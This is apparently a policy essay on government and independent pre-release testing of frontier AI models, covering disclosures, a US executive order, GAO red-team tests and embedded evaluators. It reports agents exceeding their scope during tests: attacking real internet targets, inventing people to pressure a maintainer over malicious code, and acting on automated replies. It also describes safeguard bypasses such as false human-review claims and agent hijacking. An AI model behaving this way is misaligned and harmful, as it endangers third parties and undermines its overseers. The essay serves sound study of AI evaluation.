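Both reports also came out after the models did, four weeks later for Sonnet and 13 days later for o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on release day, said that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". For those 13 days, the public knew about the testing but not its results.

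### How developers describe the tests

Developers have since disclosed more, at least in their technical documents. As with Fable 5, people usually learn of AISI's caveats about a new model only if the developer passes them on.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Government testers found they could get requests past the filters by falsely telling the system that a human had already reviewed them. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards rather than patching that one flaw. NIST had praised government testing for improving products but named none, and this post gives examples. By Anthropic's account, the testing led its engineers to do more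 work on safeguards, whereas moral hazard would have led them to do less.

But Anthropic does not mention in the post what the tests could not show. It mostly presents each weakness together with its repair, so the failures read as improvements. It thanks the testers for having "materially improved the security of our systems". That may be true, but statements like it also let a company benefit from a government's reputation.

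The table compares that post with four other documents in which a developer could have described AISI's work.

| Document | What AISI tested | Time AISI had | Version tested | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 system card, December 2024 | Not given | Not given | "A version" of o1 | Not given |
| Anthropic, post on the collaboration, September 2025 | Jailbreak filters | Not given for any single test | Several iterations, on models including Opus 4 and 4.1 | Not given |
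| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, June 2026 (cyber safeguards) | Resistance to jailbreaks | A few hours, then about two days | Final launch version of the safeguards | Given in AISI's own words |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 (alignment) | Behaviour in two sets of simulations | Not given | Not given | Given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra safety overview, September 2026 | AISI not named | – | – | – |

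The 2024 warning about release does not appear in Anthropic's post, in OpenAI's overview or in the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That section does say that AISI's tests were simulations, in which a model may behave differently than in reality, and that they covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors". These specific limits are arguably more useful than a general disclaimer to a reader judging the model. OpenAI could easily have added which version AISI tested and how long it had, because it gives both details for Apollo Research, a private evaluator that had three days with a near-final version.

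By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point page for people who won't read the system card, mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing" but names no tester, so OpenAI is not citing AISI's authority here. The overview does disclose that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. But it presents Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope", and omits that AISI tested this behavior and saw Astra go out of scope, which readers can learn only by opening the system card.

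Anthropic did something similar in June, when it included AISI's caveats in the system card but not in its statement three days later. In both cases, the caveats were missing from the shorter document, which far more people read. Experiments would be needed to show whether caveats change many minds even when people see them.

### The August 2026 incident

AISI publishes quite a few results that make model releases look bad, which it would have little reason to do if official testing only ever made them look good. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. She says that before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed in time. She wrote as a Google Public Policy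 Fellow, and Google is one of the companies whose models AISI tests, but her account does not flatter the developers.

Some of these results can also work as advertising. In 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed an average of 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 68.6%, and had completed a simulated 32-step break-in in two of ten attempts. AISI meant the finding as a warning, but Digital Watch covered it under the headline *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which could be used to promote the model.

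UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in late July that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. AISI ran seven models through a total of 122 attempts. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

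Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the models differed a great deal. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

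AISI blamed itself for part of this. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell when the agents had understood that their targets were real. It said it planned to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the incident independently.

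Commentators disagreed about who was at fault. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Scientific American blamed the agents in its headline, *AI agents went rogue again*. Neither treated a government tester's involvement as reassuring.

OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August and published its own account the next day. OpenAI (2026) thanked AISI and stressed that the test conditions did not resemble ordinary use. It disclosed a second incident, at a private testing firm called Irregular, where a misconfigured environment had let OpenAI's models reach the internet and break into a real website. It also promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it assesses their requests for internet access and lowered safeguards.

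### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then turned the incident into a test. It put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system.

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The drop suggests that AISI's silence on the subject in July had mattered. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and often overstepped it anyway. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had recognised them as automated.

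Astra also frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded this, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI was still investigating, and noted that models from other developers had attacked real surroundings after wrongly calling them simulated. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

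On 28 September AISI published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, and Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber filters were off. The 29.2% is much higher than the 12% in the system card, presumably because it comes from different runs.

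In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had behaved better than Sol. One test placed a tempting target next to a very hard hacking task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that a zero in that test did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's figures support that warning. They also show that OpenAI's description of Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", which appears in both the card and the overview, depends on the test used. They don't show that Astra behaves worse than Sol in general, because AISI built its scenario to provoke this behaviour, and a more capable model will complete more attacks even if it attempts no more of them. Without AISI, the public would have had mostly OpenAI's tests to judge by.

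Specialist readers noticed AISI's early findings. Socket, a security company, reported them under the headline *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, judged in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the outside tests added "texture rather than reassurance". Both firms work on software risk and can be expected to read a system card closely. Their reactions are good evidence that an official test doesn't automatically reassure experts, but little evidence of how anyone else responds.

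The findings did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. It began the rollout on 3 September, the day it published the card with AISI's early results. The comparison with Sol came 25 days later. OpenAI could defend the release by saying that the public version has the filters that AISI's testers had switched off.

### Bad results and voluntary access

CEPA's article praises AISI but acknowledges that it cannot impose decisions on companies. Developers can also withhold their next model from AISI, so it has a reason to soften its published findings or omit the worst ones.

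The record so far is better than that would suggest. In August, AISI published a report on an embarrassing incident involving an OpenAI model. A month later, OpenAI published AISI's unflattering results on Astra. AISI also kept early access to leading models such as Astra after the August report. Developers have a selfish reason to accept some criticism, because praise from a tester that never criticised anyone would be worth little to them.

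However, neither case tested AISI's independence much. AISI could hardly have kept the July incident quiet once it had involved GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, and contacted the other people affected. The Astra findings first appeared in a document that OpenAI controlled, alongside OpenAI's own more favourable results. The GPT-5 weaknesses were fixed before OpenAI released the model. A harder case would arise if AISI found a serious fault a week before a launch and the developer refused to fix it. Outsiders cannot know whether AISI has ever faced such a case, because they would not hear of it if AISI had stayed silent.

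OpenAI's promised review is worth watching for the same reason. After what happened in July, a developer has good grounds to ask how a tester will contain a model with its filters off. But AISI got its most alarming results from models with their filters off. If developers grant this access less often, AISI will publish fewer bad findings, even if no one asks it to hold back.

Anthropic's case comes closest to a real test. Its model took 17 of the 19 actions in the August report, and AISI then did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. No public evidence connects the two events, but the loss of access gave AISI an obvious reason to go easy on the company. AISI still published its October analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

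## US testing after June 2026: classified assessment and no public reports

AISI kept publishing findings that embarrassed developers, but in the summer of 2026 the US government began disclosing less about its own testing. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. CAISI stopped issuing its public reports at around the same time. Americans could still learn that their government had tested a model, and sometimes that it had allowed the model's release to customers, but they could learn almost nothing about the results.

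### How the executive order works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the release of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon 60 days to build classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold on them, with the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

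The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting several other officials. The order is somewhat unclear about whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, interprets the order as giving the director both decisions.

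The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order describes these partners only by their purpose, which is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that agencies might help to get covered models.

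The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the release to everyone else. A model becomes covered by being good at hacking, so "covered" is closer to a warning than an approval. The order sets no standard for safeguards and does not specify what should happen if officials dislike what they find. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit.

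CAISI does not appear in the section at all. Its parent institute, NIST, is among the bodies that the three departments must consult.

The Congressional Research Service's July briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The briefing also points out that NIST's earlier agreements with the developers did not provide for public transparency either. The two institutes had chosen to publish their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the order did not abolish a public right to see results.

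In early August a White House official said that the framework was complete and had met its deadline, and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later the Federation of American Scientists was still criticising the lack of a public definition of a covered model and of established criteria for trusted partners. Outsiders therefore can't see the result of an assessment or look up what was assessed or what score would have mattered.

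### CAISI loses its directors and its public voice

CAISI might have filled some of that gap, but its leadership has been unstable and its budget is still only $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reports. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The centre's new name uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

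By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July was an exception, but if CAISI reported only on Chinese models, Americans would learn little about the models most of them use.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. Both could happen, and a centre with more money and closer ties to the White House might test models better but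 publish less about them.

The change fits a broader move towards treating AI as a matter of national security. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that this framing invites secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy makes it harder for other regulators to rely on the tests, because an agency responsible for consumers or patients can hardly build on an assessment it isn't cleared to read. If it treats the model as already examined anyway, it is relying only on the fact that a test took place.

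So far, though, the lack of public reports has drawn attention to CAISI. The questions from Congress were about CAISI itself and didn't produce any of the missing information about particular models.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's permission

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first release after the order to show how this might work in practice. OpenAI announced three versions on 26 June, of which Sol was the most capable, but let only a small group of partners use them. The announcement came two weeks after the government forced Fable 5 off the market, which any developer would have had in mind.

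OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to an article in *The Information* relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman reportedly added that the company hoped to offer the model to everyone if the limited release went well. OpenAI seems to have expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. The public release followed in July.

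OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its public announcement, which McNeal quotes. It said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing partners' names with the government gives it much less control than letting it approve each one. OpenAI might have been playing down the government's control in public, or Altman might have been speaking loosely to staff. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government has not published the list or any decision about it.

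The order's framework did not exist yet, and events did not follow its sequence, in which officials examine a model before the partners get it. The administration was reportedly still reviewing GPT-5.6 when the preview began, and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had reportedly asked for access. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It objected to making the arrangement the long-term default, saying this would keep the best tools from users and from the people who defend networks.

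A customer who gained access in July could infer little about the model's safety, because any decisions officials made were about which customers could use it. Allowing a bank to use a model means that officials trust the bank with it, and they might do so because they think the model would be dangerous if others used it. The initial restriction was more informative than any single approval, because it suggested that someone in government took the model's hacking ability seriously.

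Lifting the restriction for the general public looks more like a verdict on the model, but several stories fit it equally well:

- Officials tested the model and found little to worry about.
- They found a problem and OpenAI fixed it.
- They found a problem, and the partners used the two weeks to repair their own systems.
- They found a problem and had no legal means, or no wish, to delay the release any longer.
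- They had not finished testing when the couple of weeks were over.

The formula for a clean result also applies to permission, if *c* now stands for the share of dangerous models that officials would both detect and keep from the public. In the same invented example, 20% of models have a dangerous flaw and the testers catch 30% of those. If officials hold back half of the models they catch, *c* is 15%, and permission lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 17.5%. If they never hold anything back, the chance stays at 20%. An outsider therefore can't learn much from permission without knowing how often the same officials would have refused it, and why.

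The Fable 5 recall shows that the government could say no that summer, but not that test results determined the decision. The order expressly creates no power to refuse. The public also could not tell from the permission how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as an agent, and learned only later, from AISI and OpenAI, that Sol sometimes attacked targets outside its task.

### Reputation without information

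Suppose the NSA assesses two models under the order. The first barely reaches the threshold. The second breaks into nearly every system it is tested on, and officials privately urge its developer to wait. Both developers release their models a month later, and both can truthfully announce that they worked with the US government beforehand. Outsiders can't tell the good result from the bad one, so any trust the announcements create goes equally to both models, though only the first deserves any.

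Developers may also say more than the minimum when it suits them, as Anthropic did with its one sentence about CAISI's opinion of Fable 5. A wary reader could take a vaguer announcement as a bad sign, but only if the reader knew that developers were free to quote their results. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify whether a developer may repeat a classified assessment in public.

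Classifying a test's results also hides how well the test was done. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake made along the way. If the results are classified, outside specialists can't tell whether the government's testers checked the whole sequence of actions or only the outcome.

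The Associated Press notes that the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A buyer can compare two cars and an engineer can dispute the test, but neither is possible with an NSA assessment of an AI model.

This argument is right about information, but its claim that secret testing gives a release an unearned reputation is not fully supported, because people may not trust a secret test. Civil liberties lawyers and policy researchers clearly didn't, and a public that distrusts intelligence agencies might find the NSA's involvement alarming. If people ignored secret testing altogether, it would give a release no unearned reputation, and the only loss would be the useful facts the public doesn't get. But the critics quoted so far follow AI policy professionally, so their suspicion is weak evidence of how a hospital manager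 would react to reading that the government has approved a model.

There are also decent reasons to keep at least some results secret. Most obviously, publication can spread dangerous knowledge. A full account of how a model broke into a network, for example, would teach attackers something. A developer could also train a model to do well on published benchmarks without making it safer. AISI probably withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1 for reasons like these.

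The risk of helping hackers justifies withholding the tasks and methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold whether a model crossed the threshold, how many days the testers had, or whether anyone recommended a delay. Knowing that the government had a model for nine days, for example, would hardly help a hacker.

Secrecy may also persuade developers to give the government fuller access. Under a voluntary scheme, developers decide how much to hand over, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies taking part could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of earlier attacks on its safeguards. A company would answer such questions more freely if its rivals could not read the answers. Secrecy also lets the NSA use what it knows about foreign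 hackers in its tests, which it could not do if it had to publish its methods.

There is too little evidence about testers' access to models to show how much secrecy increases it. AISI has published unflattering results and has generally kept its access. Developers may still show the NSA things they would never show AISI, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

The order can also be defended as a security measure that was never meant to inform the public. Its stated purpose is to protect American networks, and a secret test can do that if officials use the results to warn a utility or patch a government system. On this view, nobody should read an assessment as a statement about safety. That seems fair to the order's drafters, but someone reading a press release still sees that the government was involved without seeing why. Keeping everything inside government also creates a security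 risk, because a store of sensitive details about models and threats would be an attractive target, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

### Separate assessors and published criteria

In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests ways to improve the process without making the results public. Her main complaint is that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes.

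Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint third-party assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that work for government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and technical staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts already exist.

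Under the second half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they perform. A company that had been left out could then at least check whether it qualified.

The assessors would be independent of developers, but much less so of the government. The Pentagon sponsors several of these centres, and the NSA belongs to the Pentagon. The assessors could well catch a technical error in a benchmark. They seem less likely to resist a White House that wanted a particular answer, and the public seems even less likely to hear about it. Publishing the criteria for partners would usefully let outsiders know who may receive a dangerous model early, but not how dangerous it is. The proposal would make the government's judgement more trustworthy, but it would not give outsiders much more evidence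 of whether to trust a particular model.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a test of its own. That spring its investigators had posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four gave them usable information, two for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid.

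Every chatbot at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around this with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots could assemble it in hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. Investigators checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable.

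GAO acknowledged many of the tests' serious limits. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. The investigators also added material from outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO was judging whether the information could help with planning an attack and did not claim that one would succeed. Some answers contained inaccurate maps or other errors.

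Anthropic's best objection was that the tests had no baseline. Measuring how much a chatbot helps an attacker requires comparing people who use it with people who have only a search engine. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring the gain in speed was outside its scope. The tests therefore show that the safeguards failed, but not how much more dangerous that failure made anyone.

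OpenAI and GAO described the same ChatGPT conversations differently. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses, then ran the requests again on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK, though nobody checked this independently. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted three responses that fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the requests behind them. An attacker can keep asking until something works, so even a failure rate as low as three in 325 leaves a risk. GAO maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

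Governments had already done some testing on at least two of the four model families. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. These are mostly names of families, so any match with the models that governments tested is approximate. AISI tested GPT-5 before its release, and American and British testers attacked the safeguards on two Claude 4 models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Google DeepMind and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI only in May 2026, when Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 were already available. CAISI is therefore unlikely to have tested either before release under those agreements, although AISI may have done so.

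The new findings don't prove that the earlier tests were bad, even for the tested families, because GAO asked about different dangers. It asked about conventional explosives, drones and firearms, which are not among the dangers that CAISI gives as examples, and the NSA's assessments cover only hacking. A model could do well in every government test on record and still help someone plan a bombing. A person who had heard only that the model was "government tested" would probably not expect that.

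Neither a company nor the White House could withhold access from GAO the way they can from AISI or CAISI, because GAO used products that were already on sale, did not tell the developers and answers to Congress. However, GAO could test only after release, and it published slowly. By the time its report appeared in November, the companies could all say that they had improved their products since the spring.

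The report is also relevant to the argument about dangerous knowledge. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, told Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. As a compromise, GAO published the general result and the main caveats but withheld the prompts and the names of the chatbots behind each plan. CAISI could in principle do the same.

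The compromise has its own drawbacks. GAO did not disclose which chatbot did what, so none can be credited for good results or singled out for bad ones. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more details so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. And since there was no baseline, a frightened reader might overestimate the danger, just as a trusting reader might overestimate the safety of a model that the NSA had seen.

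The publication increased scrutiny. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, and she promised that one of its first hearings would be on AI safety. According to FedScoop, she also said she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. She might have held a hearing anyway, since her party had just won control of the Senate and she was already interested in the subject. But she could now cite a specific failure in four products that many of her constituents use.

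## Independent evaluators in 2026: displaced by government testing or added to it?

GAO did not need permission to test public chatbots, but evaluators need the developer's consent to examine a model before its release. If government testing had displaced private evaluators, non-profits and security firms would have had less access as that testing grew between 2024 and 2026.

### Outside testers of six releases

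Developers and testers have disclosed the following about outside tests of six releases.

| Release | Government testers | Private testers | Time, where stated | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, AISI | Unclear | Not given | The two institutes, four weeks after release |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, AISI | Apollo Research | Not given | Apollo on release day, the institutes 13 days later |
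| GPT-5, August 2025 | AISI | Apollo Research, METR | Not given | METR for its own tests, OpenAI for AISI's |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI, and the US government by Anthropic's account | Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs, an unnamed partner | AISI: a few hours, then about two days | Anthropic, partly in AISI's own words |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Apollo Research | Apollo: three days | OpenAI on release day, AISI 25 days later |
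| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Unclear (the White House reportedly asked that AISI wait) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The true number of testers is probably higher. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists METR reports on o1 and on a Claude model from the autumn of 2024, which may belong in the first two rows. Developers also decide which testers to mention. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs, and said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

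GPT-5 is the best-documented case of government and private testers working on the same release. OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed against its operators or could plan laboratory work, and how well it could hack. AISI meanwhile attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, AISI received versions of the model with some protections removed and met with OpenAI staff weekly.

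CAISI spent that summer testing a related product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two vulnerabilities that it at first thought attackers could not use. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

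These testers were mostly looking for different things, so OpenAI had little reason to treat one as a replacement for another. A test of biological safeguards doesn't reveal whether a model deceives its operators. Crowding out seems more likely where the work overlaps, but Anthropic still used both AISI and two private firms to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 entries for system cards: three from the last five months of 2024, seven from 2025 and six from January to July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI's models, so Apollo kept its access to OpenAI through two years in which both governments were also testing the company's models. Only three entries concern Anthropic's models, the last in February 2026, when Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. If Apollo's work with Anthropic has decreased since, Apollo's reluctance is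 at least as likely a cause as government testing.

A count like this can refute the claim that government testers have pushed out all other evaluators, but it can't show whether private evaluators would have had more access without government testing. By 2026 models were more dangerous and evaluators more experienced, so private testing would probably have grown anyway, and government testing could have slowed that growth without reversing it. The count also gives Apollo's three days with Astra the same weight as a month.

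Isolating the effect would require comparable models that no government had tested, and the table contains no clear example. The next best option is to compare companies by when they signed CAISI agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. If government access displaces private access, independent evaluators' access should have shrunk at the three newer signatories after May, relative to the other two. Testing this would take data on how many days each evaluator had and what it could see, which developers rarely publish. Meta, which was not among those five companies, provides limited evidence. Apollo's assessment of its Muse Spark model appeared in May 2026, so Apollo was getting access to models from companies with CAISI agreements and from at least one company without.

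### The White House request to delay AISI

In September 2026 a tester did lose access because of a government, but that tester was AISI.

Politico first reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI tested Astra before its release,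 so the claim about policy can be true only if American officials had finished with Astra first or had made an exception.

Anthropic said it had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI because the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly also links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. The British AI minister named only a Google model when he spoke about AISI's testing in October, so it remains unclear whether AISI ever received Opus 5.5.

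The officials wanted time to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. They did not claim that American tests made British ones unnecessary. One government used its influence over companies to see the models before another did, which is different from the usual kind of crowding out.

The public may lose just as much either way, because AISI publishes many of its findings and CAISI had mostly stopped publishing. If American officials examine a model before launch and AISI has to wait until afterwards, outsiders can't read the only assessment that could affect the launch.

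AISI, a British government institute, might regain early access as one of the "trusted partners" in Trump's executive order. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify. The draft framework also required partners to store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. AISI could presumably meet these requirements, but many university groups could not. If developers adopted the same conditions for everyone who tests before release, small independent evaluators would lose access even if no one intended to exclude them.

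### OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access"

Private evaluators were meanwhile gaining access to OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total after a later return, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

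In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" work inside the company for a while instead of testing a finished model from outside. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

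| Assessor | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not given | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
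| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not given | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will see relevant code, data and records of the model's reasoning during training, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material that is infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or reveals intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names.

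Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI considerable power over the most sensitive findings. However, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. In June CAISI had no comparable way to tell readers what Anthropic's summary of its Fable 5 tests left out.

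METR may choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. In October it proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller than that. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope.

Goodfire is harder to distinguish from a contractor. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its work looks a lot like doing a job for OpenAI, since it will help the company debug its models. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

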